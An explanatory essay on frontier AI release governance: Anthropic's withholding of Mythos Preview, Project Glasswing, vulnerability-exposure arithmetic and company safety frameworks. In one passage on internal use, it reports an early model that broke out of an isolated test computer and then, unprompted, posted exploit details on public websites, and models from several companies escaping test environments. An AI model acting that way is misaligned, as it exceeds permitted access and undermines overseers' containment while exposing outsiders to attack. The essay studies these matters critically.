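# Can Industry Self-Regulation Govern a Frontier AI Company's Release Decisions When They Affect Critical Digital Infrastructure?

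## Release decisions and shared software

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time. In a release decision, the company that trained the model (its developer) chooses who may use it, when, and with what safeguards. Developers have made most of these decisions under self-regulation, rules that companies write, apply and enforce themselves, individually or jointly. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Almost every organisation runs some of that software, so a developer's release decision can affect people who have never dealt with that company.

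*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do. The plainer definition, based on capability alone, leaves open whether a given model is dangerous, which is often what people dispute when a company decides whether to release it.

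### The range of release options

A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training. While the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, the developer can refuse or record any request to the model, or cut off the user. Once the weights are public, other people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can do none of these things.

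| Option | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The developer's staff and any testers it invites | Yes, by releasing the model later |
| Restricted access | Selected, vetted users | Yes, by ending their access |
| General access with safeguards | Anyone who signs up, within limits the developer sets | Yes for future use; users keep whatever they have already obtained |
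| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights and has the computers to run them | No |

Through *Project Glasswing*, a restricted-access programme, Anthropic provided Mythos Preview for defensive work to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. For general access, a developer relies on safeguards instead of vetting. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters what users send, and watches for abuse. A developer can also combine the two approaches, opening a model to everyone for most purposes and restricting it for the riskier ones. Anthropic, for example, lets security professionals who pass a check use its public models without some of the usual cyber safeguards.

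A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but doing so disrupts its users. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Because the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Even a complete withdrawal cannot take back a working attack that someone has already built with the model.

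Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. It also cannot see how people use the copies, and if it corrects a fault, the correction reaches only those who choose to adopt it. In exchange, defenders can inspect the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, without depending on a handful of suppliers. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

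Researchers have proposed several ways to grade access to AI models between fully closed and fully open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews three of them and observes that in each one the developer decides about its own interface. These schemes set out the options available to a company but give nobody else a part in the choice.

### How one flaw reaches many organisations

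A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner never meant to allow, such as reading private data or taking over the machine. An exploit is code or a worked-out method that uses the flaw for an attack. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Once someone writes the patch, everyone who runs the software still has to install it, which can take weeks or months.

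A zero-day vulnerability, in the narrow sense, is a flaw that has no patch and is unknown to those who could fix it. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, sets out several competing meanings in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*. One covers any flaw that becomes public before a fix is available, even if the vendor has known about it for some time. In the narrow sense, a flaw stops being a zero-day as soon as the code's maintainers read a report of it, but every machine that runs the code remains as exposed as before.

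Critical digital infrastructure is the software and networks that essential services share, such as operating systems, browsers, cloud platforms and the control systems of utilities. Much of it contains open-source components, which any manufacturer may build into a product and which volunteers often maintain. One of these is wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections on billions of devices. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL. The model also built an exploit that an attacker could use to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so run a fake bank site that would look legitimate to customers.

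The maintainers of wolfSSL have since patched the flaw. Until they did, it exposed the manufacturers that had put the library in their devices, the households and businesses that owned those devices, and any bank whose site an attacker might imitate. They were at risk whether or not they had a contract with Anthropic, and most owners had probably never heard of wolfSSL. Even after the maintainers publish a patch, a device isn't protected until its manufacturer includes the patch in an update and its owner installs that update.

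wolfSSL is no oddity. The public records on a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps of its findings include flaws in the Linux operating system, the web server nginx, the encryption library OpenSSL, the database PostgreSQL, and open62541, a library that industrial machines use to communicate. In its annual study of security breaches, Verizon (2026) found that 31% began with an exploited vulnerability, more than with any other method, and that 48% involved a third party. The 48% includes failures such as a supplier's badly protected accounts, so it measures dependence on outsiders generally and says less about shared code in particular.

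### Why the order of access matters

A programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to understand how the code behaves in a case that its writer overlooked. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skill to its general ability to understand and modify complex software, which suggests that a developer could not easily remove the model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to defend it.

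Whether automated discovery of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers depends on what each side does after finding a flaw. Anderljung and colleagues expected in 2023 that it could favour defence if defenders find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers find and exploit them. That condition is hard to meet because an attacker needs only one working exploit and one unpatched machine, while defenders have to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, test it, distribute it and get it installed everywhere. AI has so far sped up finding flaws far more than the steps that follow.

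Anthropic's dashboard shows the gap between finding flaws and patching them. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, about one in eight of those reported. These figures somewhat overstate the backlog of dangerous flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms, and the model tends to rate its findings as more severe than they are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Even so, several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are badly short of capacity, and some have asked it to report more slowly.

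If defenders get a model first, they can close some flaws before attackers know where to look. If both sides get it on the same day, attackers can strike while defenders are still testing patches. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) warned in June that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

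### A head start in numbers

A simple calculation shows what a delay can buy. Suppose that defenders get a model H days before attackers do, and that each side finds a certain flaw on the day it gets the model. Suppose also that repair takes R days, from the defenders' discovery until the last affected system has the patch. Exposure, the number of days on which attackers can use the flaw against somebody, is then

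exposure = max(0, R − H)

If repair takes 120 days (R = 120), a 90-day head start (H = 90) leaves 30 days of exposure, and simultaneous release (H = 0) leaves 120. If attackers had the model 30 days before defenders, H would be −30 and exposure would last 150 days. A head start longer than 120 days would bring no further benefit for this flaw. Shortening repair by a day reduces exposure as much as lengthening the head start by a day, so if R fell to 90, a 90-day head start would eliminate the exposure. The developer has some control over H, while R depends mostly on maintainers, manufacturers and the organisations that run the software.

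The 120-day figure is illustrative, but it is plausible given published data. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and by long-standing convention finders wait 90 days before publishing a flaw's details. Installing the patch takes more time. According to Help Net Security's summary of the Verizon study, *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Adding 43 days to the two-week average gives 57 days, and adding them to the 90-day wait gives 133. These sums are crude because they combine figures from different groups of flaws, and half the cases took longer than the median. The Verizon data end in October 2025, before the models at issue here existed.

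Some deadlines are getting shorter. US federal agencies now have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four danger criteria in a CISA directive, CyberScoop reports. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens Anthropic's 90-day deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Here too, a private company sets a timetable for people who never agreed to it. A shorter deadline reduces R only if the maintainers can meet it. If they can't, the details may become public before the flaw is fixed.

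Figures on how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities are harder to interpret. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's security firm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attackers struck on average a week before the patch came out. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) studied 495 vulnerabilities newly confirmed as exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day they were published, down from 28.93% in 2025, yet the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The first report measures from the patch's release and the second from the vulnerability's publication, and a few vulnerabilities that attackers exploited secretly for months can pull a mean far below a median.

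Both reports also measure timing only for flaws that somebody exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. Of the 1,061 that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. Exposure in the formula therefore means the opportunity for attacks, not the number to expect. Garrity concludes that wider access to advanced models is, for now, more likely to help defenders. He may be right, but the public could not use Mythos Preview for much of the period he studied, so his data cannot show what a general release would have done.

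The formula also assumes that repair eventually finishes. CERT/CC calls a flaw a "forever day" if it will probably stay open indefinitely because the vendor has ended support or gone out of business, or because the operator chooses never to install the patch. This choice is more common among operators of safety-critical and industrial systems than in ordinary IT departments. Using records from the security company Qualys, Abbasi (2026) estimates in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 9% of the instances of flaws known to be under attack, about 47 million, have no near-term prospect of repair. No head start is long enough for these systems, so their operators have to isolate them, replace them or rely on other defences.

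Defenders do not find every flaw on the first day. A flaw found on day 60 of a 90-day head start has only 30 days of protection left. If repair takes 120 days (R = 120), that flaw is exposed for 90 days, compared with 30 if it had been found on the first day. R also grows with the number of flaws found, because when a model produces thousands of reports at once, the same few maintainers have to handle them and every repair takes longer. An organisation outside the programme gains little from the head start unless a participant happens to examine the software it uses.

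The most awkward omission is attackers who already have similar tools. H ends when attackers get a comparable model from any source, whatever the first developer decides, and Anthropic expects many companies to build models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. Weaker models can also help attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a simulated intrusion into a corporate network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. A company that holds back a model may therefore gain less time than it intends, and another company's early release can cut that time short.

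When a frontier model can find and exploit flaws in critical digital infrastructure, the final say over its release could rest with the developer, a group of companies acting together, or a public authority with the legal power to delay or reverse the release. Whoever decides would need rules on what evidence justifies holding a model back, who gets it early and for how long, and who may check the decision and overturn it.

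## What companies decided in 2026

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February 2026, after its staff had spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. It had not done this check for any earlier model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said that it would not make it generally available, largely because of the model's skill at attacking software. The company noted in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. The policy deals with catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, which Anthropic judged to be low for this model.

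### What the model could do

One of Anthropic's tests, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks from real open-source projects. In each, the model gets a rough description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83% with one try at each task, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic also ran 35 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the model solved every one in all ten attempts, so those puzzles are no longer useful for comparing strong models.

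The larger jump came in building exploits. Anthropic gave its models a collection of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser, and asked them to turn one into an attack that copies a secret file. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had managed this kind of exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's sandbox (the barrier that contains a compromised page) and other layers of defence. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already patched. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name exploit-building as one of Anthropic's main reasons for avoiding a general release.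 They were most worried that the model could combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in an impressive result, so the British government's tests are stronger evidence than the company's own. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the government's AI Security Institute, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better scores.

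The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack a small, badly defended network once inside. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one, because its simulated networks had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial controls, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

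The April results were out of date within about five weeks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's May retest of a newer version, which completed The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten. A utility that had found the April result reassuring no longer had reason to.

Competitors were close behind. The institute had estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* addresses the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is weak evidence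 that Mythos Preview would have been harmless, because harm depends on a model's safeguards and on what attackers actually try, as well as on its capabilities. The comparison does suggest that Anthropic was withholding capabilities that other developers already had or would soon have.

### Project Glasswing and its results

Besides Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, the outside launch partners in Project Glasswing were Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Counting the 40 or so further organisations, about 50 had access at the start. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic commits up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits pay for use of Anthropic's own model, so they probably cost the company less than their face value. Amazon, Google and Microsoft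 offer the model to participants through their cloud platforms.

Glasswing participants could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic ran automatic monitors for three categories of use: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; dangerous work that is sometimes legitimate, such as building exploits; and mostly legitimate work, such as looking for flaws. The monitors did not block anything, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do, so the main protection against misuse within Glasswing was choosing who could use the model. For general release, Anthropic planned to block the first category entirely and the second in most cases.

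The reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview matters because an intruder would have reached a version whose monitors recorded misuse without stopping it. Anthropic could cut off the intruder's access, but could not take back anything the intruder had already learned.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a good share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not report how many of the partners' flaws had been patched. There were signs of faster repair, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of fixes, but they aren't enough to calculate an overall patch rate.

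Anthropic published better figures for its separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had been patched. Anthropic offered three explanations: many reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period, it was undercounting patches because maintainers released some without announcing them, and maintainers had too much to do.

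The first explanation no longer held by the autumn. On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, of which 97 had been patched. Even if all 629 patches known by 2 November fixed flaws from that group, about 60% of the group still had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports will be false alarms, and some will have patches that Anthropic missed. But the total number of reports without a known patch nearly tripled over the same period, from 1,499 to 4,458.

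### Who got in, and who did not

Anthropic chose the participants, which it at first described broadly as organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it invited about 150 more from more than 15 countries. It wrote that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

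The 100-million test makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible while giving few organisations access, since one repair by a large software supplier reaches all its customers. It disadvantages organisations whose failure would seriously harm fewer people, such as a regional hospital group or a water company with its own control software. For two months, technology companies and a bank had a tool that most utilities lacked. Anthropic said the first group included few organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, and that the June expansion was partly meant to correct this.

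Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out. It may have had good reasons, because a published list would show attackers where unpatched flaws were likely to be. But without a list, a hospital cannot find out whether anyone is examining the software it runs, and an outsider cannot check whether Anthropic applied its own test. The announcement also did not describe any way for an organisation to contest a refusal. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had invited about 200 organisations, roughly one in a thousand at most.

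On 9 June, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview. The power and water companies invited in June had had Mythos Preview for at most one week by then, compared with nine weeks for the first Glasswing partners. Anthropic also made Mythos 5, a version of the same model as Fable 5 without the strict biological and cyber safeguards. A US export-control order soon interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

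How much this matters depends on Fable 5's safeguards. If they worked, attackers gained little from the release and the defenders' lead continued. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release at this level and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either, but it released Fable 5 seven days later. The safeguards may have been almost ready, or the company may have settled for a different standard. Outsiders had no firm way to tell which, because Anthropic both set the standard and judged whether its model met it.

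Since October the programme has looked more like an ordinary service. Security teams can now apply to Anthropic's verification scheme, which has three levels of access, and Glasswing members are moving to a level called Specialized Access.

### OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's November pause

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August and slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company could not yet rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" capability threshold in its own safety framework. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached the threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities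 to trusted testers.

In April, Anthropic had withheld the whole model from the public, including its ordinary programming and research abilities. OpenAI proposed to give the public everything except the dangerous capabilities. Ordinary users lose less under OpenAI's method, but it relies on filters to distinguish defenders' requests from attackers', and anyone who gets past them can use the full model. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within five months, the two companies had arrived at similar policies, though each still chose its own trusted users.

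Neither approach limits what a company does with a model internally. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger system, which it called Model 2, and had no plans to release it. Its staff nevertheless used the model heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Internal use can also affect outsiders. A tester told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of an isolated computer and message a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments, and some broke into real systems. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes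 these escapes as the background to Anthropic's next decision.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that scan requests and answers for signs of abuse. He wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has no end date. Models already on sale remain available, and Anthropic had updated both Mythos and Fable in the preceding months.

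Amodei announced a six-week delay in the same essay, but press accounts differ on what it covers. CyberScoop describes it as a delay to the latest model's release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, describes it as a delay to the early training of the next model, from November to January. CNN's account fits better with Amodei's separate remark about classifiers, and it would mean that training could resume in January while the release pause continued.

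The pause was probably expensive for Anthropic, which had gone public only eleven days earlier, and Amodei called the company's delays costly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such steps as an example he hopes competitors will feel pressure to follow. But Anthropic still sets the test and judges whether it has passed, as it did with Fable 5, and it can end the pause whenever it is satisfied with its own classifiers.

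### What governments had to do with these decisions

No statute required any of these steps, and according to the public record, the companies initiated each one. Governments were usually involved in some way, however.

| Decision | Known part of governments |
|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview (April) | Government organisations were among the outside testers who had the model, Anthropic reported |
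| Anthropic expands Project Glasswing (June) | The expansion followed several weeks of collaboration with the US government, the security industry and others, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI slows Astra (August) | OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, a White House official told Axios |
| Anthropic pauses general releases (November) | Anthropic had already signed an agreement with President Trump to police its own models, Scripps News reports |

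OpenAI's case is the clearest, because the official described a plan that the company already had. "Collaboration" in June could mean anything from a courtesy call to a veto over the list of partners. The descriptions also come from companies that like to be seen acting responsibly and from an administration that, in OpenAI's case, stressed that the company had acted voluntarily, so any private pressure would be unlikely to appear in them. The government exercised more direct control through the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and through the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI agreed to at the government's request.

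### The cryptographic weaknesses

Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, are harder to repair than a flaw in a browser, which its developer can patch. If the mathematics is weak, every correct copy of the algorithm shares the weakness, and the algorithm must be replaced in every product that uses it. Replacement cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and may decode later. Repair takes years, so almost no head start in the earlier calculation would be long enough.

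Anthropic published its first results of this kind in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. The first seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The second worked on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher, which is the most widely used of its type. Neither affected a system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing ideal. The world is moving to new "post-quantum" algorithms, and experts can still learn which are sound before everyone depends on them.

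While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption already in use on the internet and told the US government. The discoveries came to light in the autumn. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and also breaks foreign codes, then reportedly asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German press report, the agency wanted them to confine such work to tightly defined teams that coordinate with it. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery but said there was no immediate danger.

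On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* quotes at length. The companies said they had restricted access to their findings about the flaws and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and would move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned. The two companies may therefore need almost seven months to protect themselves, and most organisations will take longer.

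The statement announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in the Khaleej Times, treated this as apparent confirmation that the companies were still running tests. A day later, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of its sources said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and its sources said Google's work had come to a near-standstill in November, according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). Both accounts could be true if a small team working with the agency continued while everyone else stopped, but neither the companies nor the NSA has confirmed that.

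Responsibility is harder to divide here than in the earlier cases. The companies chose to look for weaknesses, report them, and speed up their own migration. The government partly shaped what the public learned, since the companies described "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Any pause in research came from an official request, with no known legal order requiring it. Reuters reported that the NSA is now considering firmer rules, including security clearances for staff who do sensitive cryptography work and a requirement that the agency see significant code-breaking results first. It is unclear whether these will become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Seeing the results first would also give the NSA, which itself breaks codes, early knowledge of which ones it can break.

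Secrecy may not last long. Two companies reached such results independently within months, and the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do whatever research American ones could not. Meanwhile, those who rely on the affected cryptography have to plan without the details. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to make decisions from "whisper networks". Ethereum's validators (the computers that confirm its transactions) depend on elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption and signatures. Buterin wrote that each day Ethereum stays on elliptic curves, its security depends on trusting that the companies are not hiding attacks from its users.

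## Company safety frameworks and joint pledges

The policy that left Anthropic free to decide about Mythos Preview is a safety framework, a published statement of which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework.

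A safety framework is one of four forms of self-regulation. It binds only the company that wrote it, which can also rewrite it. In an industry agreement, several companies make promises to one another, often through a body they fund. The main example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In a government-brokered pledge, officials bring the companies together and announce the result but gain no legal power to enforce it.

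Industry rules backed by statute are stronger, because a regulator supervises the private body that writes them. American stockbrokers, for example, answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that makes and enforces rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Frontier AI has no such body. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, but each developer writes its own.

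### One release under three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework put a model through similar steps but set different rules for each.

| Step | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability threshold | None | High: the model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself. Critical: it builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
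| Test | No fixed cyber test | Automated evaluations, followed by closer study from experts | "Early warning" evaluations, with an alert level below the threshold |
| Required safeguards | None specific to cyber | At High, before release; at Critical, during development as well | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Internal review | Staff experts draft a periodic Risk Report | A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence | A company governance body reviews the safety case |
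| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The governance body |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are the same model, but only Fable has the strict safeguards, and organisations must apply for Mythos.

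Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of AI research. None concerns attacks on software. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53. Its written procedure for the capability that led it to withhold a model in April therefore comes from a document that a law requires.

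Anthropic tested the new model's cyber skills anyway. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. This result measures how well the model finds flaws, but is weak evidence of how well it exploits them. Three outside organisations, including METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, also tested the model before its release. But under the policy, no cyber score from any tester would have obliged Anthropic to hold the model back.

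When Fable 5.2's filters block high-risk work such as building exploits, an older model answers instead. In early use, the filters blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1's did. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which may be true if the old ones blocked many harmless requests. But the policy sets no minimum for cyber filters, so the company could also have weakened them without amending it. Access to Mythos 5.2 is also wider than the vetting programme suggests, because enterprise customers who have not passed the cyber check can use it through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws.

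The policy's main internal review is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August came out about three months before Mythos 5.2. Between reports, the policy requires Anthropic to analyse the risks of a newly released model only if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on other companies' models posing similar dangers anyway.

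Even where a threshold exists, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls these assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what biological test result would have counted as crossing the threshold. He agrees with Anthropic's decision on biological weapons and tentatively with its low rating for sabotage risk, but disputes its conclusion about automated AI research. He objects mainly to the method, because a company that has not set a failing score in advance can always explain why the latest score passes.

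OpenAI's framework is more specific about cyber capabilities. A model as capable as Mythos 5.2 would almost certainly count as High, because the ability to find and exploit useful flaws automatically is enough to meet that threshold. The Safety Advisory Group would examine the safeguards and advise the chief executive before release. At the Critical level, the April 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. Astra had reached that level, so its release depended on safeguards that the 2025 text had left to be specified later.

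Google DeepMind sets its alert level below the threshold to give staff time to prepare. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the cyber alert level but not the threshold. For a model like Mythos 5.2, Google's own governance body would have to accept a safety case before general release. All three companies make the final decision internally.

### Clauses for changing or relaxing the rules

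Changes to Anthropic's policy must be "proposed by the CEO and [Responsible Scaling Officer], and approved by the Board", which consults the trust but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date", so outsiders may not learn of a new rule until the day it takes effect.

The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny. On 29 April, for example, the trust gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. On 8 July, Anthropic promised to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report, but it also narrowed guaranteed access to the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The same update clarified that a model does not cross the threshold for automated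 AI research if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress is no faster than before.

Other clauses let a company relax its safeguards because of what a rival does. They have become broader over time.

| Date | Company | What a rival's conduct can justify |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Much looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state |
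| October 2024 | Anthropic | Weaker safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent protection and Anthropic would add little to the risk |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
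| February 2026 | Anthropic | Going ahead without meeting the safety standards it recommends for the whole industry |

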